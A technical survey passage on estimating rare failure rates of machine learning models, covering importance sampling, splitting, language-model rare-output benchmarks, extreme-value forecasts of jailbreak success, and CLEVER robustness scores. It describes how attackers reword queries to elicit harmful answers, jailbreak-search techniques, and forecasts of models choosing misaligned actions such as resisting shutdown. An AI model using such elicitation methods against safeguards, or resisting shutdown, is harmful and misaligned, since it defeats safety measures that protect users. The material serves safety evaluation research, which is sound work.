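Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a second distribution, called the proposal, that produces failures often.
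2. Draw inputs from the proposal and run the model on them.
3. Give each failing input a weight equal to its density under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal. Inputs that do not fail count as zero.
4. Average over all the draws.

The expected value of this average is p if the proposal can produce every input that fails. The proposal also affects how far a single estimate is from p.

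Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian and the model fails above 5, so p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A good proposal is a Gaussian centred on 5 with the same variance. The model fails on half of the draws from this proposal, and the weight of a failing input x is exp(12.5 − 5x), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. About 570 draws give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need about 350 million.

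### Searching for the likeliest failures

In this example the auditor knew where the failures were. With a real classifier someone has to find them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, do this for Gaussian inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, and for models whose output is piecewise linear, such as ReLU networks and random forests. The model fails when its output reaches a threshold. The search runs as follows:

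1. Find the failing input a with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from μ. This is the likeliest failure.
2. Remove every input x for which (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0. These inputs lie beyond a flat surface that passes through a and touches the ellipsoid of equal density there.
3. Repeat the search among the failing inputs that remain, and stop when there are none.

The points found this way are called dominating points. The proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point, all with covariance Σ. With r points, a failing input beyond the flat surface of a point at distance D has a weight of at most r × exp(−D²/2), so no single draw can have an outsized effect on the average. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of draws required for a given relative error grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while p shrinks exponentially.

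Finding the nearest failing input is hard because a neural network is a complicated function. But each ReLU is either on or off, and each split in a tree sends an input left or right. Once those choices are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear. A mixed integer programming solver searches over the choices and can prove that no nearer failure exists.

The main test used a public dataset of telescope images, in which a classifier uses ten measurements per image to tell showers caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees and a network with 40 hidden units, both about 86% accurate, and took one image that both classified correctly. They then estimated how often Gaussian noise in the measurements would change the predicted label. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. They present the narrow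 95% confidence intervals, obtained with 50,000 draws per estimate, as a sign that the estimates are accurate.

### What happens when the search misses a region

An estimate can have a narrow interval and still be far too low if the proposal misses some of the failures. If the model in the single Gaussian input example also fails below −4.5, the true failure probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. An auditor who knows only about the failures above 5 keeps the proposal centred there, so the chance that a given draw falls below −4.5 is about 1 in 10²¹. The estimate therefore settles at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, one-thirteenth of the true value, even though the reported relative error with 10,000 draws is only 2.4%.

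The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because draws at −4.5, each with a weight of about 10¹⁵, would bring the long-run average up to the right value. In practice the auditor will never see one. Bai and colleagues warn that missing a dominating point makes the relative error explode. Two related papers, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), prove for an example of this kind that the measured error can look small while the estimate is systematically too low.

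Adding a second Gaussian centred on −4.5 to the proposal solves the problem, and about 950 draws then give a relative error of 10%. A missed region matters only if it holds a substantial share of the failures. If the second region began at −6, it would add 0.3% to the total failure probability.

The assurance in the telescope test therefore comes from the exhaustive search, not the intervals. That search is hard to scale. Forty units already allow up to a trillion on–off patterns, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that finding every dominating point in high dimensions can require an impractical amount of computation.

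### How much depends on Gaussian inputs

In the telescope test, the auditor specified Gaussian noise as part of the test. For estimating how often a model will fail on natural inputs, the Gaussian distribution is an assumption about the world, and importance sampling gives a precise estimate only of the failure rate that would hold if that assumption were true. If the single input in the example followed a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the chance of exceeding 5 would be 0.16%, about 5,600 times the Gaussian figure.

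The assumption also determines where the auditor searches for failures. Suppose a model fails when the sum of two independent features exceeds 10. Under a Gaussian with variance 1, the most likely failure is at (5, 5), where both features are moderately large. Under the t distribution, the density at (10, 0) is 45 times as high as at (5, 5), because one huge value is more likely than two large ones. A proposal centred on (5, 5) would put hardly any draws near (10, 0) or (0, 10). Reweighting those draws to the t distribution afterwards would not help, because the auditor would again have missed the main failure regions without any warning.

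Resampling observed inputs avoids choosing a parametric family, but it cannot produce a value larger than the largest in the data. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) argues that this limit matters much more for heavy-tailed problems than for light-tailed ones. If the sum of ten independent Gaussian inputs is 5 standard deviations above its mean, each input is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above its own mean, and an ordinary dataset contains plenty of such values. With heavy-tailed inputs, a sum that extreme usually comes from one very large input, which may well be larger than any value in the data.

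### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting does not require the auditor to locate the failures in advance. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing, with failure when the score reaches a level τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < τ,

p = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ given score ≥ the last level before it).

None of these factors has to be small, so a modest sample can estimate each one. The adaptive version picks the levels as it goes:

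1. Draw N inputs, usually called particles, and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the particles, say 40%, lies above it. Discard the others.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are N particles again.
4. Move each particle by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The rule for accepting steps keeps the particles distributed like ordinary inputs above that level.
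5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches τ, then multiply the shares that survived.

Take the Gaussian input that fails above 5, with the input itself as the score. The first levels are about 0.25, 0.99, 1.52 and 1.95. After sixteen levels, the threshold stands at 4.92 and two thirds of the particles are already above 5. The estimate is

0.4¹⁶ × 0.67 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

With 2,000 particles, the relative error is about 11% if the random steps make the copies practically independent. At 900 steps per particle at each level, the procedure computes nearly 30 million scores. That is a tenth of what plain sampling would need for the same accuracy, but far more than the few hundred draws of a well-placed proposal.

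Splitting can also miss failures. If the inputs near one group of failures score low until they are very close to failing, the early rounds discard the particles there. A model that misbehaves only on an exact password is the extreme case, because an almost-correct password scores no higher than any other input.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a benchmark for language models. A model takes a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, assigns every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a given target token when the input is random. The decision boundary separates inputs on which the model outputs the target from inputs on which it outputs some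 other token.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They tested eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python tokens and English words, and drew each token independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They compared four estimation methods and limited each to about 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

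**Gaussian logit difference** is a parametric baseline that models the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian. If the target's logit is on average 12 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap is six standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

**Quadratic logit decomposition** works with the model's activations just before the final layer that produces the logits. It rescales the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction, then finds the shortest rescaled vector that gives the target the largest logit. If activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely such vector, so it serves as a dominating point. The method splits each activation into a part a along that vector's direction and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b turns 65,536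 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these for which the target has the largest logit.

This is a large gain if both parts contribute equally to the rare output. For independent Gaussian parts that contribute equally, Wu and Hilton calculate that the method needs about p^(−1/2) samples, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over plain sampling. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If the two tended to be large together, the artificial activations would include too few cases where both are extreme. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

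**Token-by-token importance sampling** raises the probability of tokens that favour the target. At each position i, it multiplies a token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is a linear estimate of the token's average effect on the target's logit and T is a tuning constant. With T = 1, a token that adds 2 to the logit becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to one that adds nothing. The method updates s after every batch of draws. Because it treats positions separately, it cannot account for cases where the target has the highest logit only when the last two tokens match.

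**Random-walk importance sampling** changes one token of an input at a time, favoring replacements that should raise the target's logit. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, each input appears in proportion to its original probability times exp(target logit / T). It proposes changes using a technique for finding jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p̂ is the estimate,

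loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate, so a given relative error counts equally at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The table gives averages over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single estimate a method could report for every token, and it stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
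| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian fit is barely better than a constant, and both forms of importance sampling beat the methods that extrapolate from activations or logits. But this ranking compares adjusted estimates. The loss is infinite when p̂ = 0, and importance sampling often returned zero because it found no input that triggered the target. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's output x into axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known reference probabilities, holding out one token at a time to avoid overfitting. The Gaussian fit had a similar adjustment with its own formula. An auditor estimating the probability of a real rare failure would have no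 reference probabilities for fitting these adjustments.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolating from activations could prove useful, because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause failures, which is sometimes impossible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

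### Splitting with a heavier-tailed model

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, distributions and reference probabilities to test a method that applies splitting to activations. Splitting is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete, whereas activations are continuous and can change in small steps. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score reaches zero. The method uses 2,000 particles and keeps about 40% at each level, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels, with 22 factors of 0.4 and a last factor of 0.57.

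The random steps require a density for ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations as before and model each of the 512 coordinates as an independent t variable with 5 degrees of freedom. Splitting therefore assumes that all coordinates are independent and that their tails follow a formula. Quadratic logit decomposition also assumes independence, but only between two parts of an activation, and it takes the values of those parts from real data.

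### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss, so that they could score raw estimates, including zeros. Their loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p̂ = 0. The factor p^(α−2) makes a given relative error count about equally at every level of rarity. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the loss for some errors when ε = 0.

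| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |

At α = 1.5, the two directions count equally. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

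When p is known, the loss is lowest at p̂ = p for any α, which is roughly what statisticians mean by a proper scoring rule. When p is uncertain, the best estimate depends on α. Suppose an auditor thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. At α = 2, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁶. At α = 1.5, the factor p^(α−2) gives the smaller value more weight, and the best estimate is 10⁻⁷. The mean is the right figure for predicting harm, because this auditor should expect about 5,000 failures over a billion runs, while the estimate at α = 1.5 would predict only 100.

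The next table gives the average losses of four methods on raw estimates.

| Layers | α | Token-by-token importance sampling | Random-walk importance sampling | Quadratic logit decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
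| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last, mainly because the scoring now penalizes its estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results.

When errors in both directions count equally, splitting is clearly better for one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties for two-layer models. The near-tie is due to the hexadecimal strings, without which the two-layer averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for quadratic logit decomposition. Even the best scores are poor, since an estimator whose every answer was about 110 times too high would also score 17. A typical estimate is better than that because a few very bad estimates dominate these averages.

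At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition scores best at every size because its errors are mostly overestimates. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Suppose one method is always 10 times too high, and another is exactly right for 99 tokens out of 100 and 1,000 times too low for the last. At α = 1.5 they score 2.96 and 0.59, so the second is better. At α = 2 they score 1.40 and 9.9, so the first is better. An auditor worried about missing a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the first method, but its advantage comes from overestimating. Multiplying a more accurate estimate by a safety factor could serve the same purpose.

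The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ gets only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs, for a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison at α = 1.5 with targets grouped by rarity. For the rarest targets, splitting had by far the lower loss at all three model sizes. For targets above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two- and four-layer models. Splitting's advantage is therefore mostly on the rarest outputs. Noise in the reference probabilities doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because it persists among rare targets with at least 50 hits.

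### The tail assumption in the activation model

Splitting estimates the probability under the fitted t model, not under the real distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu checked how much this matters with twelve target tokens for each of three distributions, on the two-layer model. For hexadecimal strings, they counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Model of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
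|---|---|
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| t with 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

The choice made little difference for Python tokens ending in a colon and for English words, but an auditor would not know beforehand whether it matters. The 65,536 activations used for fitting provide little information about events that occur once in a billion, and the default of 5 came from tuning on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure.

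A model in which the coordinates share one heavy tail, so that they tend to be extreme together, had no such failures. The improvement is only one token, which is too little to show that the shared tail is better. Whatever tail is chosen, the particles may also move to activations that no actual text produces.

Repeating the procedure will not expose these errors because, as with a missed dominating point, the estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. In Parulekar and Liu's five repeat runs per token, the typical spread between runs was at most a factor of about 1.3, but the errors varied across tokens with standard deviations ranging from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000.

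On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds with splitting and 1.3 seconds with quadratic logit decomposition, not counting the time to collect activations, which both methods require.

### From four layers to large models

The rankings are a weak guide to large models, since they changed even between one layer and four. In Wu and Hilton's tests, token-by-token importance sampling did better than random-walk importance sampling with one layer but worse with four. They explain that larger models are less nearly linear and depend more on interactions between tokens. That trend should continue, which counts against methods based on a linear approximation. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether, in a much larger network, splitting would keep its lead or independent t variables would describe the activations.

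The events also differ. The failures that matter involve long answers or sequences of actions, whereas a company worried about one particular token could filter it out. The model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and the words in its prompts depend heavily on one another.

The general techniques also apply to language models. Angell and colleagues, whose million-query example appeared in the first section, modify a model's activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweight those answers to match the original model's probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method related to splitting that works on partly written answers. It samples only from the original model, but from time to time shifts the sampling budget towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end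 in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and modern large models.

All such methods need a good score for unfinished answers. The ideal score is the probability that the answer will end in failure, given what the model has written so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this score is the failure probability p itself, so anyone who could compute it would already have the estimate. Learning the score from examples is also hard, because ordinary runs produce only one failure per 1/p attempts on average.

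Checking the estimates is even harder. The reference values for the small models took about 100 billion runs in total, which is infeasible for a large model that writes long answers. Auditors can compare an estimator with plain sampling only on failures common enough to count, and must assume it stays accurate for rarer ones.

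## Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test set

Importance sampling and splitting steer sampling towards a model's failures. An approach that takes less computation is to run the model on an ordinary random sample, fit an extreme value distribution to the worst few results, and estimate how bad the results would get in a larger sample. As in splitting, the auditor needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing.

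### The elicitation probability of a query

For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability of a query, the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. Because its word choice is partly random, a model may refuse a request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next word, but 74% got at least one when it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choice.

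Suppose an auditor measures the elicitation probabilities of m test queries, and the model will receive a much larger number, n, once deployed. The auditor wants to estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they range over many powers of ten but cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into a score,

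ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is −2.9 for p = 10⁻⁸, −2.2 for 10⁻⁴, 0.4 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.99. They then assume that the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above a high level ψ satisfies

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative, so that the upper tail is a straight line on a plot of log S against ψ. This is the generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0 and a scale of −1/a. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest test scores, treating the i-th highest as a level that about i/m of all queries reach. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

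ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The argument for a straight line is partly an analogy with training language models. As developers use more computing power, the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power. Jones and colleagues expect a similar pattern because drawing more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation.

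If the line continues forever, as assumed, some queries must have elicitation probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. If no query could succeed more than 20% of the time, for example, the scores would have a ceiling, and a long enough extrapolation would exceed it.

### A forecast with invented numbers

In an invented example, an auditor tests 1,000 queries. According to the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The corresponding scores are −2.91 and −2.22, so a = −3.32 and b = −14.3. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the forecast probability.

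| Number of queries n | Forecast Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32% |

If the model answers each test query once, the auditor will almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, the worst one is forecast to draw a harmful answer about 10% of the time. Adding up the probabilities over all 100,000 gives an expected 0.57 harmful answers, so the chance of at least one is about 44%.

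The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the level for one query in 1,000 were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to 1.1%. If it were 10⁻³, the forecast would rise to 38%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000, so the deployments were 10 to 900 times larger.

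The comparison method fits a Gaussian to all m scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (m = 1,000, n up to 500,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

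An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%.

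Like every Gaussian threshold, the log-normal fit has the weakness that the middle of the data determines the tail. If the line is right, the log-normal tail is also too light, which matters most for the second row of the table. In the invented example, a Gaussian curve through the same two points would forecast a highest probability of 4% among 100,000 queries, fairly close to the line's 10%. But it would forecast that only 1.4 in a billion queries have an elicitation probability above 50%, about 1/130 of the line's forecast.

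A more realistic test counted any answer containing a key piece of information. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and made forecasts for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. The probabilities of eliciting these answers were much higher than those of eliciting specific sentences, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten.

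They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. For single questions, their method's average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

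Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores depends on which queries happened to be in the test set, and that a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the line holds. They suggest that the method could still extend to deployments of billions of queries, a much longer extrapolation than they tested. With m = 1,000, the ten fitted points span one power of ten in rarity, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for a billion queries extends the line by six more powers of ten.

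### Rare kinds of query that the test set lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses three causes of error in such forecasts. Random variation in the test scores makes a line through ten points too high on average. Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the line assumes, and too high if they have a lighter one. The forecast is also too low if a rare kind of query is missing from the test set.

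Suppose that in the invented example, one query in 10,000 is in an unusual language and has an elicitation probability of 50%. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line would still forecast 10%, and the problem would not be detectable from the ten fitted scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum found serious underestimates with real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose this case to illustrate a large error,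 but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

The queries in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than prompts from real users. The error figures from these tests may therefore be too optimistic for an ordinary deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could use the method before an audit, but it doesn't help an auditor assessing a finished model.

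### Estimating the distance to the boundary

An older method, the CLEVER score, applies extreme value theory to the surroundings of a single input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it to estimate a lower limit on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters an input's label, give only an upper limit, because a better attack might find a closer point.

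Let g(x) be the network's output for the predicted class minus its output for another class, so that the boundary between the two is where g = 0. If g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance within a radius R of the input x₀, the label cannot switch to the other class within a distance of

min(g(x₀)/L, R).

With g(x₀) = 2, L = 4 and R = 5, that distance is 0.5. For a smooth network, L is the largest size of the gradient of g within the radius. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

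1. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the input, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit an extreme value distribution with a finite upper end (negative ξ) to the 500 maxima.
4. Use the estimated upper end as L.

In every setting, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fitted distribution for at least 93% of images. But the test is too lenient because it compares the distribution with the same maxima used to fit it, and it cannot show whether the estimated upper end is right.

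Comparing the scores with actual attacks is more informative. On average, the scores were below the distances at which attacks succeeded, as lower limits should be. But for the image classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the distance found by one strong attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, so the score was certainly too high for those images. For the other two ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

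Random sampling can easily miss the steepest gradient. The ImageNet inputs have 150,528 dimensions, and in a ball with that many dimensions, almost all the volume is near the surface. With R = 5, nearly every sampled point is therefore close to 5 units from the image, whereas the average scores for these networks were below 0.7.

Weng and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the size of the gradient takes only finitely many values. The steepest gradient may therefore occur only in a tiny region that no sample hits, and the gradients sampled elsewhere may not indicate how steep it is. Strictly, the limit theorem for maxima does not apply to a distribution with finitely many values.

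### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample rounds each input value before passing it to an ordinary, easily fooled network. The combined function is flat except for tiny jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point. CLEVER therefore gives the highest possible score, R, as it would for a constant function, although the network is about as easy to fool as before.

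CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but it does not exclude functions that replace each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, and any finite sample will miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. Goodfellow added that computers round all numbers, so a very small gradient can become exactly zero and cause the same failure by accident, giving the user a good score and no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes its inputs. If a rounding step blocks the gradient, the designer can compute the gradient as though that step left its input unchanged. They tried this on an image classifier with two such steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. For the easiest target class, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression, so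 hiding the gradient no longer raised the score.

This reply applies only when the user knows about the masking and can work around it, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. It does not help a user who is unaware of the masking. It also does not answer the general objection, because the overestimates for Inception-v3 occurred on an ordinary network without any defence.

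CLEVER remained in use as a reference method. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of ways to estimate L, still presents it as an application of extreme value theory. Detecting masked gradients remained laborious. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that researchers who suspected masking had to design a stronger attack for the specific network, and it proposes measuring the degree of masking directly. An auditor can reasonably report a CLEVER score next to the distance found by the best available attack, but should not use the score to certify a safe distance.

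### Large errors of a network that replaces a calculation

Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, consider networks that approximate a slow calculation. The error on each test point is the absolute difference between the network's output and the exact answer. By the same rank argument as in conformal methods, the error on a new test point exceeds the largest of N earlier errors with probability 1/(N + 1).

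If the inputs stay within a closed, bounded range and both functions are continuous, the error has a largest possible value x*, so ξ cannot be positive. Standard estimates of ξ often come out positive anyway. Junike and Oesting therefore estimate x* first, from the largest observed errors, and then calculate

ξ = average of log[(x* − e)/(x* − u)] over the k largest errors e,

where u is the next largest error. Every term is negative, so the estimate is too. The chance of an error above x, and the average amount by which errors above u exceed u, are then

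P(error > x) ≈ (k/N) × [(x* − x)/(x* − u)]^(−1/ξ) and mean excess ≈ (x* − u)/(1 − 1/ξ).

They tested this on a network that prices American put options, contracts that give the holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. With N = 100,000 test contracts and k = 270, u was about 0.33 US cents. The estimated chance of a larger error was 0.26%, and the true figure, measured on 100 such test sets combined, was 0.25%. Errors larger than u exceeded it by an average of 0.03 cents, which also matched the combined data.

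The first of these agreements is little evidence for the tail model, because at x = u the formula reduces to k/N, a plain count, which here is 0.27%. The fitted tail affects only the estimates for larger errors, which were accurate down to a probability of 0.01% and unreliable below it because x* is hard to estimate. But 0.01% of 100,000 contracts is ten, so an auditor could have estimated even that probability by counting, with a relative error of about 32%. The experiment therefore shows that the method can describe the largest errors in a test set, but not that it can predict much larger ones.

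Junike and Oesting also tried Markov's inequality, which bounds P(error > x) by the mean squared error divided by x² without assuming a shape for the tail. Its bounds were far above the true probabilities.

### When inputs change or an adversary chooses them

The three methods extrapolate over different things.

| Method | Sample | What it extrapolates to | Assumed tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 queries | The worst query in a larger set | Exponential in ψ |
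| CLEVER (Weng and colleagues) | 512,000 points around one input | The steepest gradient near that input | Finite upper end |
| Junike and Oesting | 100,000 test points | The chance and size of large errors | Finite upper end |

The query forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and this is the first assumption to fail. Jones and colleagues tested neither a shift in that distribution nor attackers who adapt to the model's answers. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries works one time in ten, so an attacker who finds it needs about ten attempts. The attacker can also search for it deliberately. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a query's probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an attacker can try rewordings and keep those that help. The number of queries n then no longer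 measures how far the search for a failure has gone.

CLEVER is meant for adversarial attacks, and its bound would hold in any direction an attacker chose if it used the true value of L. But it assumes that random sampling will find the steepest gradient, which is doubtful because an attacker looks for the directions that random sampling misses. Each score also applies to only one input, so the auditor has to recompute it whenever the input changes.

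A change in the mix of contracts changes the pricing network's probability of a large error, even if the network stays the same. Junike and Oesting kept the test contracts inside a narrower range than the training contracts because many machine learning methods perform poorly near the edge of their training range. Their estimates therefore don't apply to contracts near that edge. A trading partner who could choose the contracts would pick those that the network misprices most. The probability of a large error on a random contract would then be irrelevant. Only the maximum error x* would limit the loss on each contract, and x* is the quantity that the method estimates least reliably.

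## Checking a tail assumption and knowing its limits

Thresholds, importance sampling and forecasts from worst cases all depend on an assumed tail. An auditor can check that assumption on scores, features or errors, but only within the range of the data, and a wrong assumption can pass any of the standard checks.

### Three samples with known tails

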